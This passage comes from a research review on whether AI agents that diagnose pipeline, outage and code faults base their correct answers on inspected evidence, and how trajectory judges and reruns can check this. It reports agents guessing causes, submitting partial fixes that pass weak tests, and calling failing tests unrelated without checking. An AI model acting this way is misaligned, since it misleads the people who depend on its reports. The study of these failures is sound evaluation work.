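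Error messages probably explain much of this. If someone renames a column, a later step fails with a message that names the missing column, and an agent can work out the cause without opening the table where the change happened. In the pilot, GPT-5 found the cause of every such fault, but its average recall was only 0.37, and 92% of its runs ended in an unsupported correct answer. The message is evidence, and a developer might well draw the same conclusion from it, but it doesn't establish where the change happened, so the agent has still skipped a step in tracing the cause.

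To test the role of these clues, Kwok and colleagues hid the detailed logs from GPT-5 mini and described the symptom only in general terms. In 20 runs per condition, its correct answers fell from seven to two, and the unsupported ones among them fell from three to none. In a separate test with GPT-5, hiding the logs but keeping the precise symptom made almost no difference. The wording of the symptom evidently mattered more than the logs, although the first test was very small.

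The 18% figure also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as unsupported. In a larger collection of 20,026 runs, the share of right answers that were unsupported was 31% with a cutoff of 0.3, 41% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.6. Unsupported answers occurred on much the same kinds of fault at every cutoff, so the measure is better for comparing faults than for estimating how often agents guess.

### Inspecting evidence without using it

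Kwok and colleagues state that recall measures how much of one accepted path an agent inspected, not whether its answer depended on what it found. They tried to measure dependence in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Whenever the agent first opened an object on the path, the program replaced the result with a notice that access was restricted. In the ordinary runs, the agent had given 17 supported correct answers and three unsupported ones. When it could not read the evidence, it changed only two of the supported answers and none of the unsupported ones.

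If the supported answers had depended on the hidden evidence, more of them should have changed. The agent may have found the same facts elsewhere in the pipeline or settled on a likely cause before it looked. Even the two changes could be due to chance, because the researchers did not repeat the ordinary runs to see how often answers change when no evidence is hidden.

An agent can also see the decisive evidence and fail to recognize what it means. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the rule that keeps order numbers unique, which let in a duplicate order and inflated later totals. GPT-4o mini opened the rule in all 30 runs. The tool's output showed that the rule was not enforced and that one row broke it, but the model never named the rule as the cause.

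The measure can also be too strict, because an agent may find the cause by a valid route other than the accepted path. For 7 of the 64 tasks, Kwok and colleagues found a shortest route from symptom to cause that covers less than half of the accepted path. An agent that followed such a route would have traced the fault but still received the "lucky guess" label. Kwok and colleagues did not check how many of the 75 unsupported answers arose this way, and they have not yet had experts judge whether each run's evidence was sufficient. High recall is therefore useful evidence but not proof, as with the cause chains of Smytzek and colleagues.

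### Training agents to inspect the evidence

Evidence recall can also serve as a training signal. Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an older open-weight model, in two ways. In one, it learned to imitate good investigations. In the other, it attempted each task 12 times and earned a higher reward for right answers with more of the evidence path inspected. On about 500 tasks outside the training set, the results were:

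| Training | Right answers | Share of right answers without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Imitation | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Reward for right answers and evidence | 36.7% | 5.4% |

After imitation training, the model almost stopped inspecting the path, and its average recall fell from 0.82 to 0.07. Rewarding the model for evidence increased both inspection and recall, and also produced more correct answers.

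However, the model may not have needed a reward for evidence to improve. On renamed columns, rewarding right answers alone cut the unsupported share from 62% to 29%, and adding the evidence reward cut it to 21%. This may be because tracing the fault leads to the right answer more often than guessing does, so a reward for right answers favours tracing.

The benefit was much smaller on the 64 tasks of the main experiment. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave 75 right answers in 128 runs before a related form of training and 77 in 127 afterward. The share of right answers that were unsupported fell only from 13.3% to 13.0%. So the large improvement may be limited to tasks and models similar to those in the training experiment.

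### The right service and the wrong explanation

Researchers have found a similar gap in outage diagnosis. Many online applications consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A fault in one can slow down or crash others, so the service that triggers an alert is often not the one with the fault.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, built a set of 500 such failures. They knew which fault had started each one, so they could work forward from the cause and label each step to the symptom. Averaged over 11 models, the agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. The difference is 14.5 percentage points, or about 19% of the cases in which they named a faulty service.

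The definition of a right answer made a bigger difference. Some failures have more than one cause, and the agents found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. Under the looser rule, an agent could get credit for finding one of two faulty services, even though fixing only that one could leave the system broken.

According to *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning failures in outage diagnosis, many evaluations compare the wording or meaning of the agent's explanation with a reference explanation. A partly wrong diagnosis can then score well because it resembles the right one, so its errors can go unnoticed.

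In a larger study, *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues collected 5,000 trajectories from nine agent programs on 500 of the failures in an existing benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) had introduced that benchmark to address the concern that simpler tests overstate how well diagnosis methods work. Lu, Fang and colleagues labelled the services each fault affected and the links by which it spread, then compared these with the links the agent reported at the end of its run. They scored the links by F1, which combines precision and recall.

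Even when an agent named the right service, its average F1 score for the causal links was at most 0.67. Lu and colleagues conclude that agents reach right answers with partial causal maps. But some of their reference answers combine several routes from the cause to the alarm. If there are two routes of three links each, an agent that reports one full route has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67, although it has explained how the fault reached the alarm. The score also covers only what the agent reported, and an agent could report a correct link without checking it.

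In 57% of 684 runs on a second benchmark, agents claimed that a fault had spread between two services without testing the calls between them. Lu and colleagues then gave the agents a summary of the available data and instructions to check their evidence before and after investigating. The share fell to 45%, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark.

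More computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a test repeated five times, the instructions and the summary together raised accuracy from 43.5% to 52.5% and used about 319,000 tokens per case. The instructions alone used more tokens, about 344,000, but reached only 47.6%. Accuracy rose here along with better handling of evidence, which suggests that the evidence helps produce the right answers.

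### Patches that pass the tests

In code repair, the usual sign of success is that the project's tests pass. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked at how agents reached that point in 1,136 successful runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their program compares each run with other successful runs on the same task. It also gives credit for exploring, editing and testing in a sensible order. It classed 122 runs, or 10.7%, as a "Lucky Pass", meaning that the patch passed but the process scored below a fixed cutoff. These runs fell into five groups:

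| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| The agent made a partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| The agent made a quick fix and did not check it | 19 |
| The agent took an unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| The agent explored at length without focus | 5 |

The 41 partial fixes are wrong answers that passed because the tests did not catch what was missing. The 15 unusual but valid approaches are false alarms by the study's own description.

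The score measures how orderly a run was, so it is weak evidence of causal grounding. An agent could find the right file by its name, edit it and run the tests, all in perfect order, without knowing why the bug occurred. Another could try four changes and test each one, which would look messy but come closer to Zeller's intervention test, since the agent would see which change removed the failure.

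Kwok and colleagues show more directly that a repair can succeed without a diagnosis. They wrote simple scripts that filled in missing values or removed duplicates without investigating anything. The best script for each task restored the expected row counts and totals in the pipeline's output for about half of 53 faults, but the scripts identified the cause of only 6%.

### Whether stronger models guess less

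In one experiment, stronger models appeared to guess more. Kwok and colleagues compared three OpenAI models over about 72 runs each:

| Model | Unsupported correct answers, share of all runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.04 | 0 to 0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |

The lucky-guess rates of the weakest and strongest models differ by 0.21, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.32, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But these rates are shares of all runs, and only a correct answer can count as a lucky guess. If a fifth of every model's correct answers lacked support, the rate would be 0.04 for a model that was right 20% of the time and 0.16 for one that was right 80% of the time.

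The share of right answers that lack support is the better measure of a tendency to guess. In the pilot, which used the same three models, this share was 27% for GPT-4o mini (3 of 11), 33% for GPT-5 mini (10 of 30) and 33% for GPT-5 (16 of 49). Among the seven newer models in the main experiment, the share had no clear relation to accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 14.8%, but its interval runs from 0 to 26%. Stronger models therefore produce more unsupported right answers mainly because they produce more right answers, and there is no good evidence that a given right answer from a stronger model is more or less likely to be a guess.

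The other studies fit this fairly well. When Lu and colleagues replaced a Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the score for the links in correct runs rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. Claude did handle long chains better. It was right in 85.7% of cases where the fault was five links from the alarm, compared with 57.1% for Qwen. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) summarises a study of five models on an earlier outage benchmark, in which the most common kinds of mistake persisted in the stronger models.

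In code repair, the rate of lucky passes depended more on the model's version than on its general strength. Sahoo and colleagues found lucky passes in 0.5% of successful runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.7% of those by its successor, Opus 4.6, which often made short fixes without checking them. GPT-4o solved the fewest tasks of the eight models, but only 4.1% of its successful runs were lucky passes. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

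### When a right answer is enough

Risse and Böhme defended their bug-tracing agent by arguing that users want the right commit, however the agent finds it. This argument has some merit. If an error message already identifies the cause, inspecting three more tables costs money and may add nothing. A right answer is also some evidence of a sound investigation. In the second benchmark that Lu and colleagues used, runs with wrong answers averaged 3.29 kinds of process defect, such as an untested link, while runs with right answers averaged 0.71.

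Outside a benchmark, users usually have no answer key to tell them whether the agent is right. An engineer with a broken pipeline has only the agent's conclusion and whatever evidence comes with it. At the 48% average accuracy in the DataTrace experiment, an engineer who relied on the conclusion alone would be misled about half the time.

A list of inspected objects may not help the engineer much either. Over all runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher average recall than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.84 versus 0.69) but was right less often (19.5% versus 63.3%). The engineer needs to know what each object showed and how that leads to the conclusion.

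The reply is weakest when a wrong candidate closely resembles the right one. With the same model and instructions, Favia's agent wrongly accepted look-alike commits at about four times the rate of random ones. DataTrace can plant similar decoys, such as an incident report that blames the wrong part of the pipeline, but none of the 896 runs in the main experiment contained any, so its accuracy figures don't show how the models would do against misleading evidence.

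A smaller experiment that included decoys supports the reply. Before training, Qwen3-30B named a decoy as the cause in 7% of runs. After training on good investigations, it did so in at most 1%, and its correct answers rose from 23% to 34%. But it also inspected less of the evidence behind its correct answers, and the unsupported share of them rose from 10% to between 30% and 39%, depending on the training set. The tests used new examples of the same kinds of decoy, so the model may simply have learned to recognise them.

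Unfamiliar systems cause a different problem. Kwok and colleagues also tested three of the newer models on 40 real incidents, in which a query ran without error but answered the wrong question:

| Model | Right on planted faults | Right on real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0% |

A user who relied on DeepSeek's record with planted faults would have been badly misled. Its share of unsupported answers would have given little warning, because at 17.0% it was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 14.8%. Older models also did very badly on 34 large pipelines built from real business software. GPT-5 had been right in 82% of the pilot runs on small pipelines, but on the large ones it inspected an average of 4% of the evidence path and never found the cause. Both comparisons show that right answers on one kind of system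 may not carry over to another, but missing evidence may not be the reason, since the new tasks differed in several other ways.

### The same symptom with a different cause

A direct test would keep the symptom the same and move the fault. In the exchange-rate example, one version would have the wrong rates in `stg_fx_rates`. In the other, the rates would be correct, but `stg_payments` would use the previous day's rate. The dashboard would show $124 million in both versions. An agent that always blames exchange rates would be right about the first version and wrong about the second, while an agent that checks both tables could tell them apart.

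Researchers would divide the agent's correct answers on the original version into supported and unsupported ones, then compare how often the agent was right about the second version after each kind. If it was right 90% of the time after a supported answer but 40% after an unsupported one, scoring only the original answer would miss a real weakness. If both figures were about 85%, the missing evidence would matter little and scoring only the answer would be reasonable. The test would need hundreds of unsupported answers rather than three, a comparison within each kind of fault, and repeated runs on the unchanged version to measure chance variation.

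## What an agent's recorded steps can and cannot show

An engineer who receives a single diagnosis usually has the agent's trajectory, but no second version of the fault to test the diagnosis on. The engineer can often tell from the trajectory that the agent skipped some evidence. It is much harder to tell whether the evidence the agent did see affected its conclusion, because the trajectory doesn't show what the agent would have concluded without that evidence. Finding out requires running the agent again with something changed, which takes far more work than reading the trajectory.

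### Rules that a program can check

The easiest method compares the agent's tool calls with its conclusion. A program can check whether the agent opened the file it blames, looked for evidence against its conclusion, or made a lookup that the task requires. If an agent blames `clock.py` but no tool returned a line of that file, it did not check the sign there during the run. Failing a check is therefore good evidence that the agent skipped a step, but passing is much weaker evidence that it used what it found, since an agent can open a file and ignore its contents.

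Storhaug and colleagues built a rule like this into Favia, under which an agent that gave a verdict without looking up the vulnerability report was relying on memory or on the commit alone. With Llama, the agent skipped the lookup in 24% of successful runs on similar candidates, compared with 0.8% for Gemma and none for Qwen. The researchers read these runs and found many of them reasonable, because the commit changed only documentation or plainly irrelevant code and the agent could reject it without knowing what the vulnerability was.

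That probably doesn't explain all of the skipped lookups. Plainly irrelevant commits should be more common among random candidates, yet Llama skipped the lookup slightly less often on those, in 21% of runs. A better rule would flag a skipped lookup only when the agent accepts the commit. An agent can reject a typo correction without reading the vulnerability report, but it has no good basis for accepting a commit as the fix for a flaw it hasn't looked up.

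When an agent says that its changes did not cause a test failure, its recorded steps can show whether it checked. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, had ten agents extend software features in several stages, without telling them whether their earlier stages worked. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran on its own work failed. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or had been there before. It could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases.

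An excuse can be true even if the agent did not check it. Of the stages that ended with a failing test, 45.2% passed the benchmark's hidden tests of the new behaviour, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing test. So the label identifies claims the agent had not verified, and a reviewer still has to find out which are false.

Agents that react to contrary evidence seem to succeed more often. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of agents that work through a command line. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Among the runs with such signals, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones before they became unrecoverable. The people who labelled the failed runs knew the outcome, which may have made ignored warnings easier to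 see.

A rule for whether the evidence supports the whole answer is harder to write. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares one such rule with a model that read the full record of each run. Across 1,917 runs, the rule accepted 20.9% of answers as grounded and the model accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of answers, almost all of which both rejected. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. These figures imply that both accepted about 2.5% of answers, so the rule rejected most of the answers that the model accepted. The comparison can't show which of the two was wrong when they disagreed.

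### Scores for searching, reading and editing

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed method that scores each stage of the agent's work. A program called TRAJEVAL extracts the files the agent viewed, the functions it saw and the functions it changed, then scores each set by recall and precision against the files or functions in the developers' fix.

They applied it to 16,758 trajectories and sorted the failed runs by the first stage at which recall fell below one half. The table shows four of the seven models, running in the program SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified:

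| Model | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited the wrong functions | Edited the right functions, but wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.6% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% | 7.2% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |

A developer can use these scores to see whether an agent needs better search or better judgment about the code it finds. Which one it needs depends on the task. On a benchmark with four programming languages, GPT-5's most common failure was reaching the right files but missing the right functions (41.3%).

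But the scores are a poor guide to causal grounding. In the example of the wrong date, one agent might open `export_report.py`, follow the call to `now()` and open `clock.py`. Its search precision is 1/2, because only `clock.py` is in the fix. Another agent might search for "timezone", open only `clock.py` and name it without reading the arithmetic. Both agents have a recall of 1, but the second has a precision of 1, so the agent that matched a keyword scores higher. The evidence recall of Kwok and colleagues avoids this error by counting the whole path from fault to symptom.

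An agent can also receive a low recall for a valid repair if it fixes the bug in a different place. This seems uncommon on easier tasks. Among 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the solutions to the same task always had some changed functions in common, and in 93.7% of cases they changed exactly the same ones.

A trajectory can also contain a correct fix that is missing from the final patch. Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the developers' fix and later overwrote it. When the researchers submitted the earlier versions, all five passed the tests. An agent that abandons a correct fix may not have known why it was correct, but it could also have been responding to a misleading test result.

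An agent can find the right file and form a plausible causal explanation but still write the wrong fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 tasks that had short fixes but that none of 19 agents had solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution for certain screens, then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The agent understood the doubling and tried to prevent it in the display code. The developers' three-line fix instead restored the original value before saving. Location scores can't distinguish between these two levels of the same causal chain, and the researchers found the difference by comparing the patches.

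### Why the length of a run is a poor signal

A developer might treat a long trajectory as a sign that the agent is lost. Mehtiyev and Assunção tested this on 9,374 trajectories from the 19 agents, which had all attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%.

But hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail them more often. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents had solved and others had not. The relationship then reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. A program that flagged long runs would mostly flag difficult tasks, and one that flagged short runs might mostly flag weaker agents.

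The order of the steps was more informative. Agents that read more before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on validation (0.50). However, one agent solved 78% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps spent on validation. These correlations compare whole agents, and each agent behaved in much the same way on simple and complex tasks, so they offer little help in deciding which of one agent's answers to distrust.

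### Models that judge trajectories

A judge model reads a trajectory and decides questions such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Unlike a simple rule, it can compare a claim with the text a tool returned, if it receives that text. The model that labelled Favia's errors did not receive it.

People and automated judges often agree when the question is narrow. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, the judge's decision on whether the retrieved text supported a claim matched the human decision for 91% of 67 claims from ten trajectories. For *FEATUREARC*, three models labelled each stage and the majority decided. The first author then labelled a sample without seeing their answers, and agreed on 41 of 44 judgments about whether an agent had verified its excuse for a failing test. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 82% to 98%, and it measures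 agreement with only one person.

An agent's evidence is harder to judge than its result. *EVIDENT* (2026) compares how people and judge models assessed 126 trajectories of agents that operate graphical interfaces. The people and models rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen the necessary evidence and whether that evidence supported its claims, especially when the evidence was an image.

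Judges also have their own biases, and *BabelJudge* (2026) names three that can affect how they assess trajectories: preferring the longer of two runs, overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and overlooking wrong values passed to a real tool. It proposes testing for these by damaging a correct trajectory in a known way and checking whether the judge still prefers the original. To test whether a judge notices superficial association, one could delete the step in which the agent read the faulty function and leave its concluding explanation unchanged. A judge that rates both versions equally is probably responding to the explanation alone.

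The hardest task is noticing a bad assumption while the agent is still working. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,184 failed runs, and two people checked the labels against the full trajectories and finalised them. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of the error that decided the run, at 30.7%. One agent tried to use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that the `sudo` program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. The labels are probably good, but the two people's high agreement (a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94) may partly reflect their starting from the same draft.

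They then gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already gone irrecoverably wrong. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the irrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It almost never flagged a run in advance. A warning from such a monitor therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the run can still succeed.

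A mistake in a trajectory may also be harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. A judge asked to find the first mistake may therefore identify it correctly but misjudge how much it mattered.

### Why written reasoning may not explain the answer

All these readings rely partly on what the agent wrote. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it describes what determined the answer. A language model writes both its reasoning and its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything in the prompt. The written reasoning can affect the answer because it becomes part of the prompt. A function name or a comment that the reasoning never mentions can also affect the answer, as the false comments did in the experiments on short programs. Training that rewards only right answers does not directly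 reward the model for listing everything that influenced them.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images, summarises research in which right answers came after logically flawed steps, and agents trained on outcomes did not act as they had reasoned. An agent's account can also leave out good evidence. For example, Favia's final explanation for rejecting the VLC commit left out the agent's discovery that the flaw was already repaired.

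The most detailed evidence on coding agents comes from *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 400 runs by four models, all open-weight because commercial models usually hide their full reasoning. A model split the reasoning into single claims about the task, and an agent checked each claim against the original code and documentation. The average run contained 191 claims, and at least 9.6% were false, or about 18 per run. Claims about how the existing code behaved were wrong more often (13.5%) than claims about what the task required (5.5%).

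The number of false claims in a run barely predicted failure, since 96.7% of successful runs contained some. The researchers worked backwards from the defects in 188 incorrect patches and traced 127 of the patches to particular false claims. In one case, the agent had written that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two. The researchers then replayed runs with the false claim corrected just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, but only 11.5% of the corrections were enough to solve the task.

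This shows that agents can act on what the reasoning contains, but it is weaker evidence that the false sentence caused the original defect. The correction also supplied a true fact about the code, which might have helped an agent that had made the mistake for some other reason. Replacing the false claim with a neutral sentence would better separate these possibilities. If the defect remained, the false sentence probably reflected the misunderstanding rather than caused it.

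### Removing evidence and running the agent again

In an intervention, researchers change what the agent sees and record whether its behaviour changes, so the result does not depend on the agent's own account. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that take consequential actions with tools, some agents still acted when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. They reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence. The study describes its measurements as showing "observable support rather than internal reliance", and the rules and scores above have the same limit.

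Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, removed evidence one piece at a time. Their agent, running a small model from 2024, answered questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each passage it had read, they deleted that passage, kept the earlier steps the same and let the agent continue. They then combined three changes into one score:

effect = change in answer quality + change in the quality of the next search + change in the number of turns

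Each term is rescaled from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that the passage helped. A passage that made no difference scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4.

One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A model that read only this passage could not answer, yet the agent needed the name for its next search. In the wrong-date example, the line in `export_report.py` that calls `now()` has the same role. It contains no defect, but it supplies the name that leads to `clock.py`. A judge who checks only whether each piece of evidence supports the answer would undervalue that line.

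Across 23,322 deletions, 35.7% of passages scored above 1.4 although they had not helped a separate model that read them alone. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that nearly every passage that mattered to the agent was bound to fall into this group, because only 3.3% of passages helped the separate model at all. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

On average, deleting a passage made the final answer very slightly better. Some of the apparent effects may therefore come from changing the prompt at all, since even a small change can lead an agent to take different steps. Deleting passages already known to be irrelevant would show how large that effect is.

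### Restarting from successive steps

Restarts can locate the point at which a run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the value of a partial run as its chance of eventual success:

V(hₜ) = probability of success when the agent continues from step t with its remaining budget

To estimate a run's chance of success after step t, researchers restore the files and messages to their state after that step, let the agent continue several times with fresh random choices, and count the successes. If 9 of 32 continuations succeed after one step and none of 32 succeed after the next, the second step removed most of the run's chance of success. This happened in a Matplotlib task when the agent ran a file search that led it to focus on the wrong class, although nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

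They built such curves for 47 failed runs by an agent using the model Qwen3.6 27B. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step where it occurred was usually ordinary, such as reading a file. In 30 runs, however, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, with no single step accounting for most of the loss.

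Four judge models from OpenAI had also marked the first mistake in each run. Only seven of their 188 answers identified the decisive step. At 66% of the steps they marked, the measured chance of success did not fall. Part of the reason is that 43 of the 162 marked steps came when the run already had almost no chance of success, so the chance could hardly fall further. The estimates are also rough. With 16 continuations on each side and a success rate near 30%, chance alone produces differences of about 16 points, so a real drop of ten points could easily be missed.

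False alarms on successful runs were a clearer problem. The two newest judges each marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, while a person did so in one and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The person and Claude worked from a version of the trajectories prepared for annotators. Although they raised few false alarms, neither was good at finding the decisive step. Among the marked steps that the researchers tested, the success rate did not fall at half of the person's and 9 of Claude's 12.

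Shen and colleagues used the measured curves to identify a point in 30 of the failed runs where starting again looked better than continuing. Fresh runs with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. They calculated that restarting at a judge's marked step would instead have lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 points.

This precision required an average of 331 continuations per curve, and about a quarter of the trajectories could not be replayed exactly. In simulations, even the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The procedure also locates a loss without explaining it, so the researchers read the steps around the drop and inferred that agents had adopted a wrong diagnosis.

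Researchers could apply the same method to correct answers by tracking the agent's conclusion instead of its success. Suppose they restart an agent just after its first keyword search, before it has opened any code, and 19 of 20 continuations name `clock.py`. If the agent names `clock.py` just as often after the researchers correct the sign in that file, reading the code has little effect on its conclusion. If the answers change, the agent is using what it reads, even though its original answer was predictable from the search results.

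### A worked counterfactual rerun

A counterfactual rerun is a simpler way to test a particular cue. In an invented set of 50 runs, each on a different bug, an agent blames a harmless function with a misleading name. Researchers replace that name with a neutral one throughout the code, change nothing else, and run the agent again. In 20 of the 50 reruns, the agent no longer blames the function.

It would be wrong to attribute all 20 changes to the name, because agents vary from run to run. The researchers therefore also rerun the 50 original cases without any alteration, and 6 verdicts change. The excess is:

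20/50 − 6/50 = 14/50 = 28%

The unaltered reruns are especially important because the researchers chose runs that had gone wrong. Some of those errors probably happened by chance and would disappear on a second attempt regardless of the function's name.

Treating the two sets of reruns as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 44%. Rerunning each case several times would narrow the range. It would also help show which verdicts depended on the name. The single reruns give only a total, because any one of the 20 changes might have happened anyway.

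In the 30 cases where the verdict didn't change, the agent may still have relied on a comment or file name that the researchers left in place, or on two cues that were each enough by themselves, instead of tracing a cause. A more direct test of grounding is to keep all the names and change the code so that a wrongly blamed function now causes the symptom, or a rightly blamed one no longer does. An agent that checks causes should respond to this change but not to the renaming.

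### Choosing a check

The methods differ most in what a positive result means and how much computing they need:

| Signal | What it can establish | Common false alarm or weakness | Extra agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a required lookup | It lacked that evidence during the run | The candidate was plainly irrelevant | None |
| The agent dismissed a failing test without checking the starting code | Its excuse is unverified | The excuse is true | None |
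| Low recall of the files or functions in the fix | It missed code that the developers changed | It found a valid fix elsewhere | None, but needs a known fix |
| A long run | Very little | The task is hard | None |
| A judge finds a claim unsupported | A person should look at that claim | The mistake was harmless, or the judge misread the evidence | None |
| The verdict changes when a cue changes | The cue affects verdicts, if unaltered reruns change less often | Ordinary variation between runs | One or more per case, plus unaltered reruns |
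| The chance of success falls between two restarts | The run lost ground there | Too few restarts, or a shrinking budget | Hundreds per run |

For everyday use, a sensible order is:

1. Where the project can run, test the conclusion itself. If a test fails before a commit and passes after it, the developer needs to know much less about how the agent found the commit.
2. Apply the simple rules to every run, and send back any conclusion about code that the agent never saw.
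3. Give a judge the full tool outputs and have it match each important claim to the lines that support it. A person should check a sample without seeing the judge's answers, including runs that the judge approved.
4. Repeat important diagnoses without changing anything. If the verdicts vary, no single explanation deserves much trust.
5. Before relying on an agent for a whole class of tasks, run counterfactual tests on cases with known causes, changing the names in some and the behaviour in others.
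6. Keep step-by-step restarts for research, or for failures that recur often enough to justify hundreds of runs.
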